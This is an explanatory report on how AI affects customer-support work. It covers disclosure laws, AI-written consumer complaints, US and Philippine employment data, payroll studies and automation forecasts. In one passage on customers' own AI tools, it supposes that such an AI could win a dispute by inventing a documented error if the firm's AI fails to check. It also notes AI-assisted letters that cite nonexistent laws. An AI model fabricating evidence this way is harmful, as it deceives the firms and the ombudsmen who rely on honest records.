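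Senators Gallego and Justice introduced the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (US Senate, 2025) in July 2025. According to TCPAWorld's *TALK TO A HUMAN OR PAY THE PRICE* (2025), firms would have to tell customers at the start if they are dealing with an AI or with someone abroad, and transfer them to a person in the United States if they ask. The bill would also penalise firms that move call centres overseas. It is partly about jobs, and it applies the same disclosure and transfer rules to a skilled support worker in Manila as to a poor chatbot. *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* (Mitchell, 2025) reports analysts' fears that the bill would create more problems than it solves. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

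State laws deal only with disclosure. Since 2019, California has prohibited passing off a bot as a person to sell things online. Since 2024, Utah has required businesses to disclose that they use AI when a customer asks. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to tell customers when they use a chatbot that could pass for a person. None of the three laws gives customers the right to a human agent.

### Customers with their own AI

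Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that they were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT for a service problem as the company's own chatbot. An outside tool can reduce requests to the company by explaining how to reset a router, or increase them by writing a complaint that the customer would not otherwise have written. Outside tools also weaken sludge. If 10 percent of the customers owed $40 gave up instead of 30 percent, the firm in the example would keep $4,000 instead of $12,000.

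*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, and estimates that AI had helped write roughly 18 percent of the text by 2024. The British ombudsman estimated from a small sample that AI had contributed to up to 35 percent of the replies to its first assessments. It welcomed the help for people who struggle with writing or English, but it also received incoherent letters citing laws and past decisions that don't exist. Some professional representatives, who may take up to 30 percent of an award, answered a six-to-eight-page decision with about 200 pages.

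It is harder to establish whether AI is raising the number of complaints. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in requests to public services that officials or other credible sources had linked to AI, but they caution that this doesn't prove AI was the cause. *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) lists AI among the explanations for the rise in Britain, alongside a new law on renters' rights and greater awareness of consumer rights. FSCL, a dispute service in New Zealand, investigated 49 percent more disputes in its latest year and gave both AI and a weak economy as reasons.

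AI probably contributed less to the largest surge in complaints than it seems to have. The CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026). Most were about credit reports. The CFPB lists AI tools as one of several causes, along with companies that promise to repair people's credit scores. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* (2026) found that 59.3 percent of the complaint texts published for 2025 matched another word for word. A language model would normally word each letter differently, so identical letters suggest that people used templates.

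Organisations that receive too many requests can add staff or AI, or they can make it harder to complain. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments had already added obstacles in 14 of the 84 cases. Fees and in-person appointments are quick to introduce, but they deter poorer and less digitally skilled people most. The CFPB now checks users' email addresses and phone numbers and tells them to dispute errors with the credit agencies first. The National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers, calls such steps deliberate barriers to reporting illegal conduct. Companies face the same choice, and receiving many long letters also gives them a reason to have an AI read the letters.

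None of this guarantees that the customer's AI will get her a better result. Couch-Friedman (2026), who has spent years resolving travellers' disputes, argues in *Using AI to write complaint letters?* that AI-written complaints to travel companies tend to backfire. In Priest's tests, changes to the relevant facts moved the AI systems' decisions at least 49 times as much as changes of style. A customer's AI would therefore help more by finding the receipt than by improving the letter's style. It could also help her by inventing a documented error, if the firm's AI didn't check.

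The British ombudsman has asked the financial regulator for clear rules on record keeping and disputes when a customer's AI deals directly with a firm's chatbot. If the customer and the firm later disagree about a refund, no person on either side will have heard the conversation.

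## Has AI reduced employment in customer support?

When firms such as Klarna stop replacing support workers who leave, the lost jobs appear only in employment statistics. Official figures show the United States has lost about 250,000 support jobs since 2023. It is harder to establish how many of them AI eliminated, because several other changes that could have reduced support jobs happened at about the same time.

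### The American count

Official statistics count customer support workers as customer service representatives, a category that excludes most technical support. In May 2025 American employers had 130,180 fewer of these workers than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8 percent, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses*. Total employment rose by 0.8 percent over the same year. These are the latest figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers.

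Employment fell almost as much the year before. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* reported 2,858,710 representatives. *Customer Service Representatives salary*, a web page that republishes the official data, gives 2,725,930 for May 2024, a drop of 4.6 percent. Over the two years, the occupation lost 9.2 percent of its jobs.

A second official survey covers households instead of employers. *Employed full time* (2026), on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, FRED, gives the survey's yearly averages for full-time representatives. The table compares the two surveys.

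| Year | Jobs, employer survey (May) | Median pay (May) | Full-time workers, household survey | Women among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,858,710 | $39,680 | 2,157,000 | 1,426,000 |
| 2024 | 2,725,930 | $42,830 | 1,936,000 | 1,285,000 |
| 2025 | 2,595,750 | $44,770 | 1,928,000 | 1,245,000 |

Both surveys show roughly a tenth of the jobs disappearing in two years, but the timing differs. In the employer survey, the loss is about the same each year. In the household survey, nearly all of it came between 2023 and 2024, and employment then barely changed. Each survey has a weakness that could explain the difference. The employer survey combines answers from three years, so a sudden drop may take time to appear in full. The household survey reaches far fewer support workers, so part of any yearly change may be due to chance.

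The decline is recent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* reports 2,067,700 representatives. Their number grew by 38 percent over the next 18 years, while firms were moving balance enquiries, bookings and returns onto websites and phone apps. Growth was especially fast just before the decline, with full-time employment in the household survey rising by almost 16 percent between 2021 and 2023.

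Customer support also accounts for most of the net job losses in occupations that the government expected AI to affect. In November 2024 the bureau named 18 such occupations, which employ about 10 million people. Their total employment fell by 0.2 percent in the year to May 2025. That total includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly because health care is expanding. The other 17 occupations lost 1.6 percent of their jobs, or at most 160,000, and customer service representatives made up at least four fifths of that net loss. The bureau warned that its list was not "exhaustive or definitive", and an occupation's inclusion doesn't show that AI caused a decline there.

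### The Stanford payroll study

Payroll records give a better view of which workers are affected. ADP, the largest American payroll company, processes pay for firms that employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used a sample of its records to compare workers of different ages in jobs with different exposure to AI. (Brynjolfsson also worked on the study of the AI assistant at the software company, with other co-authors.)

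The Stanford researchers kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They used ratings of how far a language model could speed up each task to rank occupations by exposure, then divided the occupations into five groups. Customer service representatives are in the most exposed group, where they are the second-largest occupation in the sample. The researchers set employment in each group to 1 in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and tracked it monthly for each age band.

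Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 times its starting level instead of 1.10). About half of this gap, which is the 19 percent reported in headlines, comes from growth in the other jobs. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

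The study first appeared in August 2025 with a headline figure of 13 percent, which came from a statistical model that compared workers within the same firm. The August 2026 revision leads with the simpler comparison, which gives a gap of 15 percent for July 2025 and 19 percent for June 2026. On that measure the gap widened by four points, rather than the six points between the two headline figures. After the researchers improved the way they match job titles to occupations, the within-firm estimates also became more sensitive to how they set up the model.

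Most of the gap comes from hiring. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people, and fewer workers have left or been let go. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, which is the opposite of what layoffs would produce. Irwin and Brown (2026) similarly suggest in *1m+ missing jobs* that AI may be slowing hiring across the whole economy rather than raising unemployment.

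Customer support employment can shrink quickly without layoffs because many workers leave each year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year for customer service representatives over the next decade, all to replace people who leave the occupation. If people leave at about that rate, employment could fall by 130,180 in a year without layoffs if employers left about 45% of the vacated jobs empty. School leavers looking for a first office job would notice the decline long before existing staff.

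### Support workers by age

The Stanford project tracks support workers separately. By July 2025, employment of those aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 11 percent from its November 2022 peak, according to the payroll company ADP's research arm. Employment was mostly flat among those aged 26 to 30 and grew among older workers. The monthly dashboard that Stanford Digital Economy Lab runs with ADP, last updated in October 2026, now shows noticeable declines in both younger groups and growth in all the older ones. The decline seems to have spread to workers aged 26 to 30 in little more than a year, although some of the difference may come from a change in how the researchers match job titles.

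This fits another of the study's findings, that in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have a degree, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers up to age 30. The researchers suggest that experience protects workers without degrees less than it protects graduates, and support work usually requires only a high school diploma.

How people use AI in a job also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its model, Claude, or work on them together with it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) increase in the handing over of tasks. Working together with the model had no such association. In the more recent usage data, which also cover firms' own software, customer service representatives are one example of the occupations where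 people hand over tasks the most.

The study finds little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Base pay excludes bonuses, which made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical worker's pay at the software company, so a cut in bonus rates for support workers would not appear in these data. In official figures, which exclude only some bonuses, median support pay rose by 4.5 percent in the year to May 2025, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Wagedex, a site that analyses official wage data, puts the rise since May 2019 at 29 percent, compared with 24.5 percent for the typical occupation.

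There are two likely reasons why pay is rising in a shrinking occupation. If employers stop hiring beginners, the lowest wages drop out of the calculation and the median goes up, even if nobody gets a rise. The work may also have become harder. David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that when a technology takes over the tasks that need the least expertise, an occupation may employ fewer people at higher wages. An AI that answers the easy questions would have this effect on a support department.

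### How far to trust the gap

The Stanford researchers call their results descriptive and say they don't estimate how much of the gap AI caused. They raise three main doubts, some of which apply more strongly to customer support than others.

The result weakens most when the researchers account for education. Exposed jobs tend to employ graduates, and the market for young graduates may have worsened for other reasons, such as poor schooling during the pandemic. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second version of the sample, it shrank from 19 to 6 points, and the 6-point gap could be due to chance. This concern applies less to customer support, because few support jobs require a degree and the researchers found a similar gap among occupations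 that employ few graduates.

The second doubt is whether the fall in employment just reversed a pandemic boom. Exposed jobs boomed in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. Relative to the least exposed jobs, young people's employment in them rose by 13 points between 2018–2019 and the middle of 2020, and has since fallen by 30. The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom. The remaining 17 came after November 2022, when relative employment was already back at its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal alone would not explain them.

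Finally, the ADP firms may not be typical. In the Census Bureau's much broader yearly survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2 percentage points and could be zero, compared with 13 in the ADP sample. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial firms, with gaps of more than 20 points in both, but they disagree about education, health care and public administration. They disagree partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights its survey. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that there are "legitimate questions" about how well the results apply to the wider economy.

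A comparison with the official figures suggests that the ADP sample misses much of the decline in support jobs. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4 percent of all workers in the sample. Even if they made up a fifth of support workers, an 11 percent fall in their number would remove only about 2 percent of support jobs, whereas the employer survey shows a 9 percent fall between 2023 and 2025. The number of older support workers in the ADP firms grew, so most of the official losses must have happened outside those firms.

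The way the researchers built the sample makes this plausible. It includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP throughout, and such firms grow faster than average. If a retailer went bankrupt in 2024, its lost support jobs would not be counted. The sample also has too few retailers, which employ 15 percent of all representatives, more than any other industry. The Stanford figures are therefore good evidence that large, stable firms have stopped hiring young support workers, but weak evidence of the size of the total loss.

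The newest payroll data suggest that the weakness in employment may be spreading beyond young workers. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in highly exposed occupations, across all ages, was 0.2 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier. It had grown by an average of 1.1 percent a year from November 2022 to April 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026).

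### Studies that find little or no effect

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies of Danish and American data find no overall effect of AI on jobs, while other studies find effects on junior workers.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's study of Denmark is the most direct challenge to the Stanford interpretation. They found the same pattern by age that the Stanford researchers found in the United States, but the decline was no larger at firms that encouraged staff to use AI than at firms that did not. If AI were replacing beginners, we would expect a larger decline at the firms that encouraged its use. This evidence weakens the Stanford interpretation less for support than for most office work. Employers that encourage staff to use a chatbot are giving them an assistant, but the most likely threat to support jobs is an AI support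 agent, which a firm can install without encouraging its staff to use AI.

In the United States, by contrast, Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Firms that adopt AI also differ from the rest in other ways, so neither study is conclusive.

Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found that firms were hiring fewer juniors into jobs exposed to AI, but they attributed this to remote work, since new staff are harder to train from a distance. The Stanford researchers repeated the analysis as closely as they could on their own data, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline after they accounted for remote work. They think differences between the data sets explain the conflicting results.

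The Budget Lab at Yale has found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in employment across the economy, using the government's household survey. A follow-up study that allowed for other differences between exposed and unexposed jobs reached the same conclusion. These findings are consistent with large losses in customer support, because the 130,180 jobs it lost in a year are less than a tenth of one percent of the more than 150 million jobs in the United States.

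A result of "no effect" can also mean that the data are too imprecise to detect one. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) estimates how large an effect these studies could have missed. Employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. Even if employers had cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment would be only about 2 percent lower, and an ordinary survey could easily miss a fall of that size spread across hundreds of occupations.

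Meng and Chen then reworked the Budget Lab's comparison to see whether it excluded the extreme case, in which every hour of work saved by AI becomes an hour of lost employment. In the time-use data, 100 hours of AI use save about 36 hours of work, so the extreme case is a loss of about 36 hours. The largest loss consistent with the employment data was about 39 hours. The "no effect" finding is therefore consistent both with employers turning all the time saved into job losses and with their cutting nothing. In another well-known study that Meng and Chen reworked, the largest loss consistent with the data was 45 hours, and the extreme case was 35.

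The margin in the first comparison is thin, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. They also assume that an hour of AI use affects jobs equally in every occupation. Their measure of AI use includes only what people report using themselves, so it misses AI agents that answer customers without an employee. The extreme case for support is therefore probably worse than the one they tested.

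### What else could have cut support jobs?

The strongest rival explanation to AI is that firms hired heavily after the pandemic and then cut back. According to the household survey, firms added almost 300,000 full-time representatives between 2021 and 2023, then lost 229,000 by 2025. Employment was still 3.5 percent higher in 2025 than in 2021, so reversing the earlier hiring could explain the whole fall.

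The timing in the household survey also counts against AI as the main cause of the first losses, because most of the fall came between the 2023 and 2024 averages. Klarna, an early adopter, launched its AI support agent in January 2024, and Alibaba was still testing one that August. Few firms could have replaced many people with AI by then. If the steadier decline in the employer survey is right, AI could have caused more of the losses in the second year than in the first.

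Interest rates are another possible explanation, because the Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing makes firms cautious about hiring. When the Stanford researchers controlled for how sensitive each occupation was to interest rates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations hardly changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. The gap has also kept growing since rates peaked. But the researchers' measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect on office work. Lee Tucker of the Census Bureau, whom Meng and Chen cite, found a 12.4 percent decline in the employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy.

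Young workers in these occupations tend to do badly in any downturn. Meng and Chen note that similar relative declines followed the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before language models. But in those episodes, employment in exposed jobs fell among both young and older workers, according to *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This time it has barely changed among the young in the national survey and may have grown among older workers. A freeze on hiring beginners would produce that pattern, whatever its cause, but an ordinary recession doesn't.

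Offshoring can explain some of the losses. A call-centre worker in the Philippines earns between about $243 and $1,948 a month, against an average of about $2,866 in the United States, according to Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers*. Philippine contact centres added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Even if each had replaced an American, they would account for less than half of a year's loss in the United States. The true share could be higher because firms also send work to India, Latin America and elsewhere, or lower because many of the new Philippine workers must be serving other countries or additional customers.

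The Bureau of Labor Statistics partly attributes falling demand for representatives to older self-service tools. These tools had been spreading for two decades while the number of representatives grew, so they can't by themselves explain why employment began to fall after 2023. They may have combined with AI, since AI support agents often work through the same apps and handle requests that the apps' menus could not.

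In Gartner's survey of support departments, cuts that managers attributed to AI came to about 3.5 percent of all support workers over 18 months. Employment in official data is falling at a pace of about 7 percent per 18 months. This rough comparison suggests that AI could be behind around half of the recent decline. However, the two figures cover different periods and firms, and managers may credit AI with cuts they would have made anyway, or leave out hiring freezes. AI is more likely to have had a large role since 2024 than before, and among new hires than among existing staff.

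### Call centres in other countries

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that the number of call-centre workers worldwide is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell year over year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, after 62 quarters without a year-over year decline. If American firms were only moving support abroad, global headcount would hold steady or rise, since cheaper workers can serve more customers for the same money.

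The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment moved in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, and since then it has stalled or fallen while other office work has kept growing. A general slowdown in those countries would have hit both kinds of work, so it doesn't explain the gap. But a fall in foreign demand for call centres alone would produce the same pattern, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI.

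The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact centres employed 1.68 million people in 2025, about 3.7 percent more than in 2024, according to trade association figures in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Rogelberg reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in August 2026 that Philippine call-centre employment had nearly doubled to 2 million between 2016 and 2025. Slok explained the growth with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines increased coal consumption because they made coal power cheap enough for new uses. Slok argued that AI similarly makes each customer contact cheaper, so firms buy more of them.

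Slok's total seems to be the 1.9 million workers in the whole outsourcing industry, rounded up, not just those in call centres. Most of the rise came before firms had AI worth using in support. His other evidence is that unemployment fell between 2021 and July 2026, from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from around 7 to 6 percent in India. Unemployment in 2021 was high because of the pandemic, so it would probably have fallen anyway. National unemployment is also a very crude measure of call-centre jobs, and for India it is no evidence about them at all. The Philippines has close to 50 million workers, so if its contact centres lost 5 percent of their staff, the unemployment rate would rise by less than 0.2 points.

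The outsourcing industry in the Philippines is still growing, but more slowly. Nearshore Americas, a trade publication, reports that in 2023 the industry's revenue grew by 9.2 percent and its employment by 8.2 percent. By 2025 employment growth had fallen to 3.7 percent, and the gap between revenue growth and employment growth had widened. We would expect revenue to grow faster than staff if AI let each worker serve more customers, but this could also happen if firms raised prices or moved into better-paid services such as financial analysis.

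Sellers reports that the trade association has also cut its 2028 target from 2.5 million jobs to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The lower end is below today's workforce. The association's president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI, changes in what clients buy and competition from other countries. The economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times that the old target was unrealistic because it required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. He adds that growth in total employment doesn't rule out displacement. Firms can cut some jobs while adding others, and the industry might have hired more people without AI.

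Both sets of figures can be right because they measure different things. The trade association counts the staff of Philippine firms, many of which work for foreign clients, whereas Revelio estimates headcount across the world. Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which people may be slow to update after leaving a job. These profiles are also less common among call-centre workers in poorer countries, so Revelio's figures may give too much weight to rich countries, where the decline started.

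The places also differ in size. Cavell estimates that there are 15.3 million contact-centre workers worldwide. Roughly 800,000 workers make up 5.3 percent of that total, and the Philippines could add 60,000 a year without making much difference.

Finally, some work is still moving to cheaper countries while the total shrinks. In the earlier invented example, an AI that easily cut costs when a support worker's time cost $6 per request was a much worse bargain at $3. An American bank might use an AI for simple requests and send the rest to Manila, which would reduce support jobs in the United States and add them in the Philippines. Replacing expensive workers first would also produce the order that Revelio found, with decline in rich countries followed by stagnation elsewhere. But the advantage of low wages lasts only until AI becomes cheaper or more reliable, and the large outsourcing companies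 are already preparing for this. Revelio notes that TP, formerly Teleperformance, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts, and that the chief executive of TaskUs has said AI could cut support costs by 25 to 50 percent.

American politics could also slow growth in the Philippines. Besides the Keep Call Centers in America bill, the Federal Communications Commission has proposed rules to bring call-centre work back to the United States. Punongbayan thinks clients may postpone expansion even before any such rule takes effect. If Philippine hiring falls next year, researchers could easily mistake the effect of these proposals for an effect of AI.

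### Where the workers go

Revelio followed people who left call centres in middle-income countries. Of those who moved to another job, only 10.8 percent went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get value from a product) or software and data work, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures cover only people who found another job and recorded it, so the average result for everyone who left is probably worse.

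Better-paid office jobs in these countries are still growing, so the problem is access, not a shortage of openings. Support workers may lack the technical skills or degrees that employers want. Their experience with customers is valuable, but it doesn't qualify them to write software, and the sales and office jobs open to them are often just as exposed to AI as the ones they left.

Women have lost more customer support jobs than men, at least in the United States. About 65 percent of full-time representatives are women. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of women fell by 12.7 percent and the number of men by 6.6 percent, so women held nearly four fifths of the jobs lost. These are small groups within the household survey, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The Stanford dashboard shows a similar pattern among 22- to 25-year-olds. In the most exposed fifth of occupations, employment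 has fallen by 4.5 percent a year for young women since ChatGPT appeared, and by 2.5 percent for young men. Young women have also done worse than young men in the least exposed jobs, so AI can't be the whole reason. The main difference is that 43.8 percent of women in the sample work in the most exposed occupations, compared with 32.4 percent of men.

In poorer countries the loss may be more serious. According to a working paper by the UN's International Labour Organization, cited by Revelio, jobs highly exposed to automation are a small share of employment in these countries. But many of them are entry-level office jobs, which have been a route into secure work for women and young people. For a young woman in Manila or Cebu without family connections, a call centre has long been one of the most dependable employers. If it stops hiring, she may end up selling goods at a market stall. People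 in such work are seldom counted as unemployed, which is another reason Slok's figures would miss the loss.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in rich countries. American employers don't require experience, so the job is open to almost anyone who has finished school. Most people don't stay long, but they learn to use a company's systems, deal with the public and turn up on time, and they can mention this when they apply for their next job.

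In the field experiments, an AI assistant helped beginners most, which should make them better value for employers. An AI support agent makes them worse value, because it takes over the simple requests they used to practise on. A firm that uses both might hire people who already know the work and give them the assistant. Punongbayan worries that the Philippine industry will demand experienced workers while making it harder for beginners to gain experience, and he proposes paid apprenticeships that lead step by step to harder work.

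Individual firms have little reason to pay for training beginners, who can take their skills to a competitor. At the industry's usual turnover, a firm that trained 100 beginners would still employ only about 40 of them a year later.

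## How far is automation likely to go, and which work may follow?

The hours of work a support department needs depend on how many requests arrive, what share of them people still handle, and how long each of those takes:

hours = requests × share left to people × time per request

Suppose requests rise by 15 percent because customers can now get an answer at midnight, AI resolves 40 percent of them, and the rest take staff 20 percent longer because the easy ones have gone. Staff hours would then be 1.15 × 0.60 × 1.20 = 0.83 of their old level, a fall of 17 percent. If instead requests rise by 30 percent, AI resolves 80 percent of them, and the rest take 40 percent longer, then hours fall by 64 percent. These inputs and those in the other two rows of the table are invented.

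| Requests | AI settles | Time on the rest | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15% | 40% | +20% | −17% |
| +60% | 40% | +20% | +15% |
| +30% | 80% | +40% | −64% |
| +30% | 95% | +40% | −91% |

In the second row, the department needs more people than it did before it had the AI. Customers who use ChatGPT to write their complaints could increase requests in this way. When AI settles 40 percent of requests, a 39 percent rise in requests is enough to keep everyone busy. When it settles 80 percent, requests would have to grow to more than three and a half times their original level. Rising demand can therefore protect support jobs while AI settles a minority of requests, but hardly at all once it settles a large majority.

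Some organisations already report that AI handles more than 80 percent of inquiries. Nicastro, in *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030*, gives figures of over 90 percent for Heathrow airport and 96 percent for Anthropic. Handling an inquiry may not mean solving it, and Anthropic's customers are unusually comfortable with AI. In the last row of the table, about 240,000 of the 2.67 million American support workers would still keep their jobs, so Altman's forecast that the work will largely disappear requires a share about as high as the one in that row.

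The formula leaves out the time people spend looking after the AI. Forrester's *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways* predicts that support workers in less senior roles will manage teams of AI agents, help them when they get stuck and give feedback on their work, but nobody knows how many people this will take.

### Shrinking without layoffs

If 60 percent of support workers leave each year, as the industry estimates, a firm with 100 of them has to hire 60 replacements a year to keep its staff level. It can cut its staff by 17 percent by hiring 43 instead. The 64 percent cut, spread over three years, comes to about 29 percent a year, or about half the rate at which people leave. The firm could therefore make either cut without layoffs, and the people who lose out would be those it would otherwise have hired, most of whom will never know they missed out on a job.

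Attrition shrinks the whole occupation much more slowly than it can shrink a single firm, because someone who leaves one call centre for another is still a support worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' estimate of 289,500 openings a year implies that only about 11 percent of support workers leave the occupation annually. If every firm stopped hiring at once, workers would also have fewer places to go and would probably stay longer. So the occupation can shrink by perhaps a tenth a year without layoffs.

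### What the forecasts rest on

The research firm Forrester predicts that AI will eliminate 49 percent of current customer service jobs by 2030. Bloomberg reported a milder version in the summer of 2026. According to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's Decimation of Call Center Jobs Has Begun*, Forrester's Kate Leggett estimated that AI would affect almost half of customer service roles, and thought it impossible to determine future job losses. The two predictions are very different, because an affected job may change rather than disappear.

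Forrester based its staffing models on assumptions about staffing ratios and containment rates. Containment overstates how many problems an AI solves, so a model that relies on it will tend to predict too many job losses. Forrester also describes companies planning their staffing as if the number of requests will stay constant. If it does, and the remaining requests take 20 percent longer, AI would have to settle about 58 percent of all requests to cut staff hours by 49 percent. If requests grew by 15 percent, it would have to settle 63 percent. Intercom reports a higher average for its own clients, but Forrester's forecast requires an average of about 58 to 63 percent across all companies, including small shops and those whose customers mostly phone.

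A fall of 49 percent between mid-2026 and the end of 2030 is about 14 percent a year. That is three times the recent rate of decline in the United States and faster than people leave the occupation, so firms would have to lay off many workers.

Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* warns that estimates of job losses are "all over the place" and that many contact centres won't reach the projected rates of automation. One reason it gives is that firms won't be ready to automate work that involves regulatory, safety or financial liability, because the consequences of failure are too serious. This is the error-cost rule, which a Forrester analyst offers here as a limit on her own firm's estimate.

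The US government expects a much smaller decline. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest projections, in *Occupations with the largest job declines*, show the number of customer service representatives falling by 5.3 percent between 2025 and 2035, from 2,666,000 to 2,524,100. Forrester expects a decline nine times as large, five years earlier.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) projects the labour force and the whole economy, uses those projections to estimate output and employment in each industry, and then divides each industry's jobs among occupations. This keeps the forecast consistent, since the jobs in all industries have to add up to a plausible total. It also makes the forecast conservative about any technology that might change one occupation suddenly.

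The projected loss of 141,800 jobs over ten years is only slightly more than the 130,180 lost in the year to May 2025, according to the employer survey. If the decline of the previous two years continued, the occupation would be 21 percent smaller by 2030 and 38 percent smaller by 2035. This extrapolation is crude, because some of the recent losses probably reversed the hiring boom after the pandemic. But economists at Anthropic point out that the government's occupational forecasts have usually got the direction right but have been little better than extending past trends in a straight line.

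In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2027 half of the organisations expecting to cut their support workforce significantly would drop those plans. In a poll that March, 95 percent of 163 support managers said they intended to keep human staff. That September, Gartner (2025) added that no Fortune 500 company would have eliminated human customer service by 2028. That prediction would hold even if each company kept only one human support worker, and Gartner also said that it expected "fewer human agents".

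The rehiring forecast for 2027 is hard to check because Gartner expects companies to bring people back to do similar work "under different job titles". Official statistics might count a support worker who returns as a "customer success adviser" in another occupation. Judging by managers' answers in August 2026, the forecast would easily come true, but only if all the managers who had rehired, or planned to, worked at firms that had cut staff because of AI.

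These forecasts are about the number of companies, not workers, so they don't contradict a large fall in employment. In an October 2026 forecast covering all kinds of work, Gartner (2026) expects employers to rehire 30 percent of the workers they dismissed and replaced with AI by 2029, often at higher cost, which would still leave 70 percent of those jobs gone.

The cost of AI could slow job cuts. Gartner (2026) predicts that more than half of customer service departments will double their spending on technology by 2028 without an equivalent reduction in staff. Suppose a department spends $65 of every $100 on staff and $15 on technology. Doubling the technology budget adds $15, so the department would have to cut staff spending by 23 percent to break even. By comparison, firms that made cuts because of AI had reduced their workforce by an average of 16.7 percent.

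### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some earlier predictions about support are hard to judge even after their date has passed. Forrester predicted that generative AI would displace 100,000 workers at the largest outsourcing companies in 2025, according to Smart Customer Service's *Generative AI Will Displace 100,000 Agents in 2025, Forrester Predicts*. Philippine contact centres grew by about 60,000 workers that year, while Revelio's estimate of the worldwide total kept falling. Neither figure shows whether the forecast was right, because 100,000 workers is less than 1 percent of the world's contact-centre workforce.

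In August 2024 the consultancy Avasant estimated that the Philippine outsourcing industry could lose up to 300,000 jobs to AI in five years and gain 100,000 new ones, for example in training algorithms, according to Slashdot's *The World's Call Center Capital Is Gripped by AI Fever*. The industry has grown so far, but the forecast runs until 2029, and the industry's trade association now thinks it could be slightly smaller in 2028 than it is today.

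In 2017 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne classified about 47 percent of American jobs as being at high risk of automation. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, compared those risk scores with changes in employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. Employment was weaker in occupations with high or moderate scores than in those with low ones, so the ranking had some value, but wages rose in all the groups. The researchers also scored occupations by how much of their work Microsoft's AI, Copilot, could help with, and those with high scores gained jobs overall. They conclude that exposure to AI doesn't automatically lead to job losses, at least in the short run. Their data end before AI agents were in wide use.

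A well-known estimate of offshoring was less accurate. It classed roughly a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later employment in most of them was still growing healthily. Both forecasts started from what was technically possible and left out the cost, how customers would react, and how much more of the product people would buy.

### A measure based on what people use AI for

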